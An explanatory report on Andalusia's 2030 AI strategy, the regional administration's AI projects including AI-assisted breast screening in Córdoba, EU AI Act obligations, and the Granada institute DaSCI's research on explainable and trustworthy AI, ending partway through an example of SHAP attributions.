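# Andalusia's regional AI strategy and Granada's DaSCI research institute

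## Who makes AI policy in Andalusia, and what the 2030 strategy says

Andalusia, in southern Spain, is the most populous of the country's seventeen autonomous communities, which are regions with their own parliaments and governments. Its government, the Junta de Andalucía, approved the Estrategia Andaluza de Inteligencia Artificial 2030 (the 2030 strategy) on 20 June 2023. In July 2026 the Junta created a regional ministry, or Consejería, with artificial intelligence in its name. The universities of Granada, Jaén and Córdoba jointly run DaSCI, a Granada-based research institute for data science and computational intelligence. In 2022 Granada bid to host AESIA, Spain's national AI supervisor, but lost to A Coruña.

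### Powers and ministries

Article 58 of Andalusia's Statute of Autonomy, the region's basic law, gives the Junta exclusive competence over the new technologies of the information and knowledge society, but only within the framework of national legislation. Article 34 gives Andalusians the right to access and use those technologies. The preamble to the Junta de Andalucía's *Acuerdo de 30 de diciembre de 2025, del Consejo de Gobierno* (2026), a decision on cybersecurity, sets out this legal basis. In practice, the Junta can decide how its own offices, schools and hospitals use AI, what training it pays for, which firms it supports and which of its data it publishes, but not which AI systems are lawful.

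The EU sets most of the rules on AI that apply in Andalusia. The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, was published in the Official Journal of the European Union on 12 July 2024, and as a regulation it binds every member state directly. Its requirements are stricter for riskier uses of AI. It bans a few practices outright, places heavy obligations on high-risk systems, requires transparency about certain others, such as chatbots, and leaves the rest largely unregulated. A regional government that uses AI in its own services must also comply. The Junta de Andalucía's *Acuerdo de 23 de julio de 2024, del Consejo de Gobierno* (2024), issued by the regional cabinet eleven days after the Act was published, describes the Act as the reference rule for the coming years.

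Spain's central government, the level between the EU and the Junta, had its own AI strategy for 2021 to 2023, backed by 600 million euros. It also planned a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which companies could test how to comply with the European rules. AESIA is also a national body. The Junta therefore makes AI policy mainly as a buyer and user of systems, a funder and an organiser.

The Junta's main instrument for AI policy is its digital agency, the Agencia Digital de Andalucía (ADA). The regional parliament created ADA in the budget law of 28 December 2020, and the Junta approved the agency's statutes on 30 March 2021. The statutes make ADA responsible for strategic planning on AI in the administration's digital transformation, and for coordinating, carrying out and following up the resulting projects.

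ADA has changed ministries twice since then. It began under the ministry of the Presidency, which is close to the regional president and coordinates the rest of the government. In October 2025 President Juan Manuel Moreno moved digital strategy and ADA to the ministry of Industry, Energy and Mines. After the 2026 regional elections he abolished that ministry and moved ADA to the new Consejería de Inteligencia Artificial, Desarrollo Digital y Administración Pública, created by the Junta de Andalucía's *Decreto del Presidente 9/2026, de 9 de julio* (2026).

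Article 15 of the decree makes the new ministry responsible for regional AI policy and strategy, information technology, telecommunications, cybersecurity and the digital economy. The ministry also covers a large area with no necessary link to AI: the regional civil service, the organisation of the administration, the inspection of services and the evaluation of public policies. The ministry in charge of the AI strategy is therefore also in charge of evaluating policy. ADA belongs to the ministry, as does the Instituto Andaluz de Administración Pública, which trains public employees. The ministry ranks last in the order of precedence among the thirteen in the decree.

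The new minister can write a strategy for hospitals or doctoral programmes, but other ministries run them, along with much else that an AI policy has to reach. The ministry of the Presidency, Health and Emergencies is responsible for health and the Andalusian health service. The ministry of Universities, Industry, Energy and Innovation is responsible for universities, scientific research and the transfer of knowledge to firms, and the ministry of Education is responsible for schools. Article 15 also leaves other ministries whatever powers they hold over AI and digital matters.

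### How the Junta drafted the strategy

Work on the strategy began with a survey of the region's AI capabilities, which the Junta presented in June 2021. The ministry for economic transformation produced it with SANDETEL, the Junta's telecommunications company, and with help from DaSCI and the Corporación Tecnológica de Andalucía. The survey identified 189 entities: 110 companies, 56 bodies that generate knowledge (mostly research groups), and 23 scientific or technological facilities. Almost 68% of the companies said they had a product or service ready for sale.

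The Junta has used the figure of 189 entities as proof that the region has something to build on. The figure shows that AI work existed in all eight provinces, but it is a weaker guide to the strength of that work, because a company with one AI product counts the same as a university department. The claim of market readiness also came from the companies themselves, and DaSCI, which helped with the survey, is one of the research bodies the survey was meant to map. ADA repeated the survey in 2024 and found 209 entities, a rise of 10.6%, made up of 126 companies, 59 knowledge bodies and 24 facilities. The second survey covered fifteen specialities, up from nine in the first.

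On 7 February 2022, the cabinet ordered a strategy for 2022 to 2025 (Junta de Andalucía, *Acuerdo de 7 de febrero de 2022, del Consejo de Gobierno*, 2022). It gave joint responsibility to the ministry of the Presidency, acting through ADA, and the ministry for economic transformation, which then oversaw the digital economy, innovation and the universities. The cabinet set four aims: to build the region's own research capacity, which it called sovereignty of knowledge; to spread AI among firms; to use AI to change the administration; and to set up structures to coordinate this work. The strategy had to include an analysis of strengths and weaknesses, objectives, actions, a governance model, and an evaluation system with indicators and expected impact. ADA's managing director, Raúl Jiménez, had justified the plan in a memo four days earlier, in which he estimated that drafting it would cost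 nothing (filed with Junta de Andalucía, *Acuerdo del Consejo de Gobierno por el que se aprueba la formulación*, 2022).

The strategy took sixteen months from mandate to approval, and in that time its end date moved from 2025 to 2030. The cabinet gave two reasons for the change in the Junta de Andalucía's *Acuerdo de 20 de junio de 2023, del Consejo de Gobierno* (2023). It wanted the plan to match the European regional development funds for 2021 to 2027 and to run alongside other Junta strategies that already ended in 2030. Both are sensible administrative reasons, but the plan now has to cover five more years in a field that changes quickly. ChatGPT, for example, appeared between the mandate and the approval.

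Accounts of who wrote the text differ a little. The cabinet stated in 2023 that all the ministries had taken part and that experts had advised. López Bravo's panel presentation, *La Inteligencia Artificial en la Junta de Andalucía*, credited a committee of 50 experts with drawing up the strategy. The Junta de Andalucía's draft, *Estrategia Andaluza de Inteligencia Artificial 2023-2030*, mentions a committee of AI experts only as helping to analyse strengths and weaknesses, and does not list its members. The official texts therefore describe the experts only as advisers. According to the 2023 agreement, which does not mention the second ministry, the 2022 mandate gave ADA the job of coordination.

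ADA announced a public consultation in the official gazette on 28 March 2023 and kept it open for fifteen days, the minimum that the mandate allowed. It received one contribution, which it evaluated and worked into the text. Few people read the gazette, so the low response is weak evidence of whether Andalusians cared about AI, but it does mean that open public debate contributed almost nothing to the strategy. Three internal reports, on gender equality, the budget and economic planning, completed the procedure.

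### Challenges, axes and actions

The approved strategy sets out four challenges, which the Junta divided into twelve objectives. The first challenge is to put Andalusia at the European forefront in the use of AI, with objectives on becoming a hub, achieving scientific excellence and attracting talent. The second is to make firms more competitive through cooperation with universities and vocational colleges, AI adoption by small companies, training and shared data. The third is to raise trust in AI and have the administration set an example of responsible use. The fourth is to spread AI through the administration.

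The order of priorities has changed since the 2022 mandate. Sovereignty of knowledge, the mandate's first aim, is no longer on the list of challenges, and the first challenge now concerns the use of AI. Ethics has become more prominent, going from half a line under research in 2022 to its own challenge and group of actions by 2023.

The Junta set up five axes of work to carry out the objectives, with 16 sub-axes and 35 actions. The consultation draft has the same totals, distributed as follows.

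| Axis | Sub-axes | Actions | Examples from the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 2 | 4 | Workshops for small companies; shared data banks for training models |
| Public administration | 3 | 9 | Catalogue of use cases; chatbots; white paper on AI in public bodies |
| Talent | 5 | 7 | AI in secondary schools; doctoral programmes; services for digital nomads |
| People-centred AI | 2 | 6 | Explainable AI; ethics advisory group |
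| Ecosystem | 4 | 9 | Regular congress; support for start-ups; quantum computing roadmap |

None of the 35 actions has an indicator or a deadline in the draft. The draft names ADA as the responsible body for five of them. For most of the others, it uses "the Junta", "the administration" or an impersonal verb. One action from each axis gives an idea of how firm the commitments are.

ADA would hold practical workshops for small and medium-sized companies on what AI is and how it works. In each workshop, participants would also look for possible uses in their own business and judge whether they were viable. ADA would also train managers. The draft promises grant programmes and a way to put small firms in touch with technology suppliers, but it is unclear how many firms the workshops should reach or how large the grants would be.

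ADA would build a repository of every AI use case in the Junta. The Junta counts its AI projects by use case, meaning one task to which an office applies AI or plans to. Departments could then reuse what others have already developed instead of paying for it again. The draft also includes failed projects, so that departments can learn from them. ADA would connect the repository with the catalogue of the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. The repository is among the most concrete actions in the draft, and it addresses the lack of a common record of AI projects, a weakness the Junta had found in its own analysis. The same analysis lists a shortage of specialists, duplicated and inconsistent data, and managers who did not see why AI mattered.

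The talent axis includes an action to attract digital nomads and AI companies. The Junta would offer them advice, a welcome package with information about the region and a more attractive tax policy. It would also include specific articles for them in a future Digital Law of Andalusia, but it was still preparing the bill at the end of December 2025. The draft strategy puts no single department in charge of the action, although different ministries handle tax, digital policy and the promotion of the region.

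Under people-centred AI, the administration would encourage research and investment in explainable AI, meaning methods that let a person understand why a model gave a particular output. The draft links this to public trust and to the European regulation, which was then still a proposal. The administration would use such methods in its own systems and publish the results. The action fits DaSCI's research, but the draft gives the institute no role in it.

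The action with the clearest outcome is a periodic congress on AI, which falls under the ecosystem axis. The Junta de Andalucía held the first one in Granada on 22 and 23 November 2023 and reported more than 2,000 registrations, 170 speakers and 65 participating companies, universities and other organisations. Five months after the strategy was approved, at least one of its 35 actions had taken place, though it was one of the easiest to carry out.

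The background to the draft is the European Commission's concept of trustworthy AI, meaning AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. European guidelines of April 2019 set seven requirements for it: human oversight, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. The Junta planned to help town councils, which have less money and fewer specialists, with a code of ethical AI and individual advice. It based this plan on the expectation that the EU's new policies would take effect in 2023, but the AI Act came out in 2024.

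### Two oddities in the consultation draft

Page 8 of the draft covers the ethical, legal and social implications of AI. According to a footnote, ChatGPT wrote the whole page, and a human expert in AI reviewed it and proposed no corrections. The Junta also left the chatbot's "Regenerate response" button on the page. It deserves credit for the disclosure, and it probably meant the page as a demonstration, but the page is weak. It lists privacy, opaque decisions, liability, copyright, lost jobs and discrimination in terms that would suit any government, and it mentions neither Andalusia nor any law. Accepting a chatbot's text without corrections on this subject fits poorly with the Junta's aim to lead by example in responsible AI, although other pages of the draft cover the European rules in more detail.

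The second oddity is a mistake in the draft's list of Andalusian technology centres, which includes a "node" for AI research in Córdoba, run by a local technology cluster, a faculty and a computing centre of the Universidad Nacional de Córdoba, and the Córdoba ministry of science and technology. That university is in Argentina, and the one in the Andalusian city is the Universidad de Córdoba, a partner in DaSCI. Nothing in the strategy depends on the entry, but the draft had passed through all the ministries before it went out to consultation, and officials who knew the region's AI centres at first hand should have noticed the error.

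### Governance and money

In the draft, ADA monitors the strategy, adapts it and coordinates everyone involved. A follow-up committee of ADA's leadership, ministry representatives and some members of an outside advisory group would meet once a year. The advisory group, made up of respected professionals with a connection to Andalusia, would also meet annually. Technical staff in ADA's directorate for digital strategy would write a yearly progress report with recommendations for the following year. The arrangement is tidy but closed, because ADA coordinated the drafting, carries out much of the strategy and reports on its progress, while the outsiders who might object see the results once a year.

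The larger gap is that the draft has no metrics or targets. The 2022 mandate required the strategy itself to include indicators and expected impact, but the draft leaves the committee to promote the design of a set of metrics during the first year of execution. The governance chapter refers to targets "in the following chapter", but it is the last chapter. The targets may have been removed or never written. Those consulted in March 2023 therefore could not know what the Junta would count as success in 2030.

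Funding is also unsettled. When the Junta de Andalucía approved the strategy, it added a clause under which the available budget limits both the strategy's development and the timing of its actions. Neither the articles of the approval agreement nor the draft's chapters on actions and governance specify a sum. The Junta can therefore delay or scale back any of the 35 actions without breaking its own plan. The cabinet used the same wording when it extended its cybersecurity strategy in December 2025, so the clause doesn't suggest special reluctance about AI. The agreement does give ADA's managing director the power to issue rules and sign contracts to carry out the strategy.

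In July 2024 the Junta de Andalucía also announced a Centro de Inteligencia Artificial de Andalucía in Granada, which it called the key to executing the strategy. ADA's staff would run it. Under the draft Digital Law, its functions include pilot projects, standards for the use of AI, evaluation of AI's impact and dealings with the supervisory authority. They also include cooperation with the ministries for health, education and universities, whose help ADA needs to carry out the strategy.

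Documents like these set out the Junta's aims, its priorities and who is responsible, but they are not evidence that a small company in Jaén now uses AI or that a citizen gets an answer sooner. Without targets, even the reported achievements are hard to judge. The cabinet's July 2024 account lists a well-attended congress and twenty more entities in the survey than in 2021, but gives no target for either.

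## AI in use in the Andalusian administration and in firms

### Use cases and spending

In July 2024 the Junta de Andalucía counted 58 use cases of AI in its own administration, up from 46 in its first count, for which the cabinet gave no date. The cabinet noted a clear trend towards generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content, and described two kinds of new project. Conversational assistants would answer citizens' questions about education, for example, or help people at crowded events. Document tools would extract data from papers in varying formats, such as invoices, so that officials could process files faster.

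A few months later López Bravo repeated the figure of 58 use cases and put the investment at 36 million euros, or about 620,000 euros per use case. The average is not very informative, because López Bravo did not break the sum down, say which years it covered or make clear whether the Junta had already spent it.

It is also unclear how many of the 58 were working. The cabinet described the first 46 as cases it had "identified" where AI techniques had an evident application, which is closer to a list of opportunities than of systems in service. Neither the cabinet nor López Bravo separated projects in production from pilots and designs, and at least one of López Bravo's examples was a prototype. Both accounts are more than two years old.

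In August 2021 Red.es (2021), a public company of Spain's central government, awarded a 4.6 million euro contract for advanced data analysis in the Andalusian health system, aimed largely at patients with chronic illnesses. The contract covered thirteen use cases, plus technical support and staff training, so it could be counted as one project or thirteen. The work seems to have lasted, since in March 2026 the health service announced a contract for hardware and software to expand its analytics platform, in Servicio Andaluz de Salud's *Contrato de Suministro (CONTR 2025 0000634765)* (2026).

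### Reading mammograms in Córdoba

Breast screening is the best documented of the systems described here. The Andalusian programme invites women aged 50 to 69 for a breast X-ray every two years. Depending on the equipment available, this is either a standard mammogram or tomosynthesis, which images the breast in layers. In Córdoba, two radiologists read each exam independently, and the programme recalls a woman for further tests if either radiologist requests it.

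In March 2021 the Córdoba programme added Transpara, a program sold by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. The software marks suspicious spots on the images and scores each one from 1 to 100 for the probability that it is malignant. The highest score determines whether the whole exam is classed as low, intermediate or elevated risk. Both radiologists see the marks as they read the images, and they still make the decision.

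In *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* (2023), Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues compared the first year with AI to the year before it, matching the two groups for age, breast density and type of exam.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 11,998 | 11,998 |
| Cancers found | 70 | 108 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.8 | 9.0 |
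| Women recalled | 5.4% | 6.1% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 10.6% | 14.6% |

The programme recalled about 80 more women and found 38 more cancers, so nearly half of the extra recalls led to a diagnosis. That is a much higher rate than for recalls in general.

The result is strong, but the study design has weaknesses. It is a before-and-after comparison, and the "before" year began in March 2020, as Spain entered its first Covid lockdown. Matching cannot remove every difference between such unusual years. The study also treated every woman whom the radiologists did not recall as free of cancer, so it does not measure how many cancers they missed. One of the five authors worked for ScreenPoint, although the hospital's own doctors controlled the data.

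The software rated 7,917 of the exams as low risk, about two thirds of the total, and the radiologists found cancer in only one of them. There were 75 cancers among the 351 exams rated elevated. These results suggested a more radical use of the software, in which radiologists might not read low-risk exams at all. But the figures don't quite prove that low-risk exams almost never contain cancer, because the radiologists could see the software's rating and may have looked less hard at exams with no marks.

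The Córdoba group had already used old images to simulate having radiologists read only the exams AI rated most suspicious. As AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce mammography, DBT workload for radiologists?* reported, Raya-Povedano and colleagues acknowledged that the simulation used one site and one supplier's software. It also could not show how radiologists would behave when reading only those exams. A live trial followed. Its registry entry, Maimónides Biomedical Research Institute of Córdoba's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*, states the hypothesis that radiologists could cut their workload by more than half if they read only exams scoring above 7.

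The trial covered 31,301 women between 2022 and January 2024. It compared standard double reading with a procedure in which the software alone cleared the low-risk exams and two radiologists, with AI support, read the rest. In *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, Allegretto reports the main results, which appeared in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. The radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%, well above the reduction the hypothesis required. The detection rate rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, and the recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%.

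The new procedure led to seven more recalls and one more cancer found per 1,000 women. That is about six false alarms for each additional cancer, compared with roughly one in the earlier study. In 2021–22 the gain in detection was clearer for tomosynthesis, but in the trial it came from standard mammograms, while results for tomosynthesis stayed stable. The evidence is firmer for the saving in doctors' time than for the gain in detection, the size of which is still uncertain.

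Under the new procedure, the software alone clears about two thirds of the exams, so no radiologist has to read them. Elías-Cabot and colleagues wrote that the procedure needs automatic image-quality checks and continuous monitoring of the software before a screening programme adopts it, according to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*. They also called for more work on the legal and safety questions.

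President Moreno has announced 3.7 million euros over four years to extend AI tumour detection to hospitals in all eight provinces, building on the Córdoba pilot, according to Born2Invest's *Andalusia Invests in AI to Enhance Tumor Detection and Public Services*. If the other provinces copy the procedure that uses AI as a second reader, they can expect more diagnoses but no large saving in work. Using AI as a filter would save that work, but it raises unresolved questions about exams that no doctor reads. For the mobile units that carry out some of the screening, the Junta de Andalucía asked contractors to send the images to the health service's own doctors for reporting.

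Two further projects are at an earlier stage. The Junta planned to start digitising the work of pathologists, who examine tissue samples, in the second half of 2026, and to add AI tools to support diagnosis. The Spanish Eye's *Andalucia vows €100m investment into its cancer care* (2025) put the cost of this work at 30 million euros. The Reina Sofía hospital in Córdoba is also taking part in an international study of software that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next five years from one mammogram, as Redacción Médica's *La inteligencia artificial calcula el riesgo de cáncer de mama* (2026) reported. Such a forecast could let the programme screen some women more often than others, but it is harder to check than a mark on an image because it takes years to find out whether a woman develops cancer.

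### Collusion, company size and olives

Most of López Bravo's other examples are office tools, including automatic calculation of the public deficit, estimates of how many people are actually present in each municipality, and analysis of users' opinions of the Junta's digital products. López Bravo named the three examples below without explaining how they work, so the steps described are the usual ones for tasks of this type.

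One system looks for collusion in public contracts, where companies that should be competing secretly agree who will win and at what price. Such an analysis uses records of who bid for past tenders, how much they bid and who won. The software looks for patterns that honest competition rarely produces, such as the same firms taking turns to win, or losing bids that are consistently above the winning one by a similar amount. It produces a list of suspicious tenders, but an investigator has to decide whether to open a case because a pattern is not proof. The system's accuracy is difficult to measure because nobody knows how many cartels went unnoticed.

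Another system checks whether a company really is a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME), to detect fraud. Under the EU definition, an SME has fewer than 250 employees and stays below certain financial limits, and a firm that belongs to a group usually has to include the group's figures. A subsidiary of a large group can look small by its own figures and claim aid meant for SMEs. The software would compare staff, accounts and ownership data, and flag firms that don't meet the definition. An honest applicant flagged by mistake might wait longer for a grant or lose it.

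The olive system is a prototype that predicts the *aforo*, the Junta's official estimate of the coming harvest. Growers and traders follow the estimate because the size of the harvest affects the price of olive oil. A system like this would typically use weather, past yields and images of the groves. Officials would still have to decide whether to publish its prediction. It would be the easiest of the three systems to evaluate, because the actual harvest is known a few months later and the Junta could compare the software's error with that of its existing method.

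López Bravo gave no accuracy figure for any of the three systems, and no public evaluation of them is known. A system still being tested may not need an evaluation yet, but if the fraud check already influences grant decisions, the firms it affects have good reason to want one.

### The automation unit

ADA also runs an Intelligent Automation Unit, which handles repetitive paperwork for the ministries, the health service and other agencies. The unit uses software robots that follow a fixed script, opening programs, copying data and filling in forms as a clerk would. It also uses document processing to turn papers into data that the robots can use.

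When an invoice arrives as a scan, for example, character recognition turns the image into text, including any handwriting. Another tool then finds the supplier, the date and the amount. A simple search pattern is enough for a standard form, while a generative model can handle unfamiliar layouts. A robot then types the results into the accounting system. If a search pattern doesn't fit an invoice, it usually finds nothing, and someone notices. A generative model may instead return a plausible but wrong amount, which the robot will copy into the accounts.

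*Serv. apoyo a la Unidad de Automatización Inteligente* (2026), a notice from the Agencia Digital de Andalucía (ADA), announced the award of a contract to develop and operate these automations. Indra, a large Spanish technology company, won the 24-month contract for 1.77 million euros and signed it on 31 May 2026. EU funds cover all or part of the cost. The notice gives a total of 5.74 million euros for all contracts awarded but lists only Indra's. Since ADA labelled Indra's part "Lot 2", the rest of the total may belong to other lots.

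Four companies bid for the contract, and none was small or medium-sized. This is a modest warning for the strategy, which is meant to build up Andalusian technology firms, because 77% of those that develop AI are small or medium-sized. A contract covering the whole administration suits large suppliers. Small firms may still get some of the work, since Indra had not yet decided whether to subcontract.

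The award notice is firmer evidence than a slide because it shows that the Junta is paying for automation on a fairly large scale. It doesn't include the number of procedures to be automated, a maximum error rate or a rule on when an official must check the result. A tender's technical specifications often cover these points, but people outside the administration would need published results to know whether the unit works.

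### The rules for the Junta's systems

The operative part of the cabinet's July 2024 agreement is one sentence, in which the cabinet took note of the planned AI centre in Granada and the new survey of the region's capabilities. The agreement approved no project, assigned no money and imposed no duty on any department. In the explanatory part, the cabinet wrote that the strategy needed internal structures to govern, supervise, control and carry out AI projects, and that the centre would meet this need. The same staff would therefore both build and check the systems. López Bravo expected the centre to take shape and receive technical staff during 2025.

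The draft Digital Law of Andalusia, still in preparation at the end of 2025, would give the centre a legal basis. Spain's Law 40/2015 already covers decisions that an administration makes entirely by electronic means, with no employee directly involved. The administration must first name the body responsible for the system's specifications, supervision and quality control, and the body that answers for the decision if a citizen appeals. An invoice robot that only prepares data for an official is not covered by this rule.

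The Junta's duties under the EU AI Act also depend on whether it develops a system, as its provider, or uses it, as its deployer. For the mammography software, ScreenPoint is the provider and the health service is the deployer. The deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor its performance, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents.

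Public bodies have further duties when they use AI for any of a list of sensitive purposes, such as deciding who qualifies for essential benefits. Before using such a system, they must assess its effects on fundamental rights and register their use of it in an EU database. They must also tell people when the system helps to make a decision about them.

Of the systems described above, the mammography software is the clearest candidate for the high-risk category, because the Act generally includes medical devices that need outside certification. The olive forecast is almost certainly outside it. The fraud checks on companies applying for grants probably are too, since the list of sensitive uses is mostly meant to protect individuals, and they would therefore carry lighter duties under the Act.

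The EU originally set 2 August 2026 as the start of the high-risk duties for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, the duties do not yet apply to the mammography software in December 2026, and Córdoba's radiologists evaluated their system without any such obligation.

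### How many firms use AI

Estimates of AI use among small and medium-sized Andalusian firms differ by a factor of five. El Español's *La implantación de la IA en las pymes andaluzas casi se duplica* (2026), published in September, reports that the share using AI rose from 8% to more than 15% in a year. The same newspaper's *El uso de la IA en las pymes andaluzas se duplica* (2026), published six weeks later, puts the share at 3.1%, up from 1.5% in 2023, compared with a Spanish average of 4.1%.

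The two estimates probably describe different groups of firms. El Español's *La IA apenas llega al 4,1% de las pymes industriales españolas* (2026) also reports the 4.1% average, which comes from a survey by IndesIA, an association of industrial companies, and covers only industrial firms. If the Andalusian 3.1% has the same origin, it leaves out shops, hotels and consultancies. Surveys also vary in whether they include the smallest businesses and in what they count as using AI, so an employee occasionally asking a chatbot to write an email may count in only some of them.

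Both estimates of adoption roughly doubled, so the growth is more credible than either level. But adoption among industrial firms in Spain as a whole also doubled from 2024, so the growth is not good evidence that the Junta's policy works. On the lower estimate, Andalusia remains behind the national average and far from the strategy's goal of being at the forefront of Europe.

A third set of figures needs more caution. López Bravo presented 56% as the share of telecommunications companies that already use AI, and 43% as the share for industry. The cabinet had used the same numbers in July 2024, but apparently to mean that 56% of the companies developing AI in Andalusia apply it to telecommunications and 43% to industry. The cabinet gave matching percentages for research groups, which supports this reading. If so, the slide presented figures about AI suppliers as much more impressive figures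 about AI users.

### Arguments for speed, and the criticism

The Junta argues that adopting AI rapidly will improve services and bring economic growth. In its July 2024 agreement, the cabinet argued that projects that were not viable two years earlier had become viable and were very likely to succeed, and that document analysis would greatly speed up administrative procedures. López Bravo suggested that technologies such as AI could become the region's third economic engine, alongside farming and tourism, and maintained that AI strengthens people's abilities and does not replace them. Herreros (2026) reported in *Juanma Moreno aboga por confiar en la IA como aliada* that the president defended AI as an ally of the administration in October 2026, provided that there are guarantees.

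The argument about viability still holds up well, as models have improved enormously since 2024. But a more capable model doesn't ensure that a particular office has clean data or that anyone checks the output. The Junta's own analysis for the strategy had found duplicated and inconsistent data, a problem that a better model can either solve or hide.

Political criticism has focused more on the health service than on AI. In October 2025 the left-wing party Adelante Andalucía demanded to know how many women in Córdoba province had suffered from errors in the breast screening programme, and its local spokeswoman called the Junta's negligence unforgivable (Priego Digital, 2025). She did not blame the software, but her complaint is relevant to it because reading the image is only one step in screening. The service also has to invite women, tell them the result and arrange further tests in time,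 and a more accurate reading is of little use if one of these steps fails. More recalls also mean more work for the hospitals that do the further tests.

A count of use cases does not show problems of this kind. The rise from 46 to 58 could mean twelve new projects and no failures, or thirty new projects and eighteen that the Junta gave up. The repository promised in the draft strategy would help distinguish the two, since it was meant to include failed projects. The count also treats a tool that sorts opinions about a website the same as one that can miss a tumour. Citizens would need other figures, such as how many days the document tools take off a grant application, how many honest firms the fraud check flags, and how often an assistant gives a wrong answer about school places. Córdoba's radiologists have published figures of this sort for their own patients, and produced the first set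 without outside funding.

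## DaSCI's research on explainable and trustworthy AI

DaSCI's researchers study how people can understand and check AI systems. Francisco Herrera, a computer scientist at the University of Granada, founded the institute in 2017. Isaac Triguero has been its director since May 2026. In *Director's Welcome*, Triguero reports more than 100 researchers, 150 doctoral students, over 60 competitively funded projects and 17 million euros in funding.

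According to DaSCI's *Organization*, the institute's highest body under Herrera consisted of the three universities' rectors, their research officials and a representative of DaSCI's management, so the Junta had no seat on it. Much of the money for the recent work on trustworthy AI came from outside the region. For example, EU recovery funds paid for *An overview of model uncertainty and variability in LLM-based sentiment analysis* (2025) through an agreement between the University of Granada and INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

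DaSCI also works with ADIA Lab, a research centre in Abu Dhabi with which Herrera is also affiliated. In July 2024, ADIA Lab and the university held a summer school on trustworthy AI in the new Granada building that houses DaSCI. More than 50 students attended, 17 of them from the United Arab Emirates, according to DaSCI's *The International Summer School organised by the University of Granada* (2024). DaSCI and ADIA Lab then launched a second school, on explainable AI.

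### Explanations for a given audience

The institute's best-known work, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* by Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), surveys about 400 publications on explainable AI. They first posted it in October 2019, and the journal *Information Fusion* published it in 2020. Four of the twelve authors, including Herrera, were at DaSCI. The others worked at TECNALIA, a research centre in the Basque Country, and at universities and companies in Spain and France.

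They define an explainable AI as one that gives a particular audience reasons or details that make its workings easy to follow. A radiologist may want to know which spot on an image raised the score, while a patient wants to know why she has to come back for more tests. The same explanation is unlikely to serve both. This definition makes success hard to measure, because what is clear to one person may not be clear to another. They accept this and list general measures of explanation quality as an open problem.

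The survey divides the field into transparent models, which people can understand directly, and post-hoc explanations, which are added afterwards. Logistic regression is an example of a transparent model. Suppose an office uses it to estimate the chance that a grant application needs a closer look, based only on the firm's number of late filings, *n*. The model computes a score, *z* = −2 + 0.5*n*, and turns it into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). A firm with no late filings gets 12%, one with two gets 27% and one with four gets 50%. An official can check the result with a calculator and tell the firm exactly what would change it.

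Models can be transparent to different degrees. A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through all of it unaided, and *decomposable* if a person can understand each input, parameter and calculation. It is *algorithmically transparent* if mathematical analysis can show how it will behave. The grant model is all three. A system with thousands of simple rules may be decomposable, but it isn't simulatable because it is too large for a person to work through unaided.

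Deep neural networks have millions of parameters and usually need a post-hoc explanation. A common method, LIME, divides an image into patches, greys out different combinations of them and records how the network's output changes. It then fits a simple linear model to the results and presents the patches with the most weight as the explanation. If hiding one bright spot on a mammogram sharply lowers the cancer score, LIME will highlight that spot. But LIME only approximates how the network behaves on images similar to the original, and the approximation can be wrong.

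### Seven requirements and an audit

An explanation doesn't tell a hospital whether its software is accurate, who can see the data or who answers for a mistake. Díaz Rodríguez, Del Ser and colleagues (2023), in *Connecting the dots in trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, therefore treat explanation as one part of a larger whole. They start from the seven requirements that the European Commission's expert group set in 2019 and ask what each one means, why it is necessary and how engineers can meet it. Applied to the breast-screening software in Córdoba, the requirements lead to questions like these:

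| Requirement | Question for the screening programme |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Can a radiologist overrule the software? |
| Technical robustness and safety | Does it work as well on a new X-ray machine? |
| Privacy and data governance | Who can see the images, and for what purpose? |
| Transparency | Can radiologists see what raised a score? |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Does it miss more cancers in some groups of women? |
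| Societal and environmental well-being | Does it improve screening as a whole, and at what cost in energy? |
| Accountability | Who answers for a missed tumour, and can an outsider check the records? |

The paper's own contribution is the idea of a responsible AI system, one that outsiders can audit and for which someone is answerable, from design through to use, under the rules of its field. An audit first checks the system against the law for its sector, the general law on AI and the specifications for its task. Accountability then determines who is liable for decisions based on the system's output.

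Díaz Rodríguez and colleagues propose carrying out the audit in a regulatory sandbox before the product goes on sale. Once a hospital program passed, a monitoring plan would collect information on how it performed in use so that the national supervisor could check that it still complied.

They wrote before the EU AI Act was final and expected sandboxes to be compulsory before a product went on the market. The Act requires member states to set up sandboxes but lets companies choose whether to enter one. High-risk systems still need a conformity assessment, but for many uses the developer can carry it out alone. An outside audit will therefore often happen only if the developer chooses to have one or a buyer, such as the Junta, insists on it.

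### Recognising architectural styles

DaSCI's researchers have also built their own systems. *EXplainable Neural-Symbolic Learning (X-NeSyL) methodology to fuse deep learning representations* (Díaz-Rodríguez, Lamas and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which they trained a neural network to recognise a monument's architectural style from a photograph of its façade. They used MonuMAI, a collection of photographs with their architectural elements labelled.

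The MonuMAI network first looks for elements such as arches and windows, then works out the architectural style from them. An ordinary network learns from the whole image and may rely on an irrelevant clue, such as the colour of the sky. The team also used a knowledge graph, a diagram of experts' knowledge that links each element to its styles. One of the authors was an art historian at the University of Granada.

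To compare the network's reasoning with the graph, the team used SHAP, a method from game theory that divides the credit for a result among the elements. Suppose the network gives a building a 10% chance of being Gothic if it has found no elements, 60% with a pointed arch, 30% with a rose window and 90% with both. The arch adds 50 points if it is counted first and 60 if it is counted after the window, so its share is the average, 55 points. By the same method the window gets 25, and the two shares add up to the full rise of 80 points.

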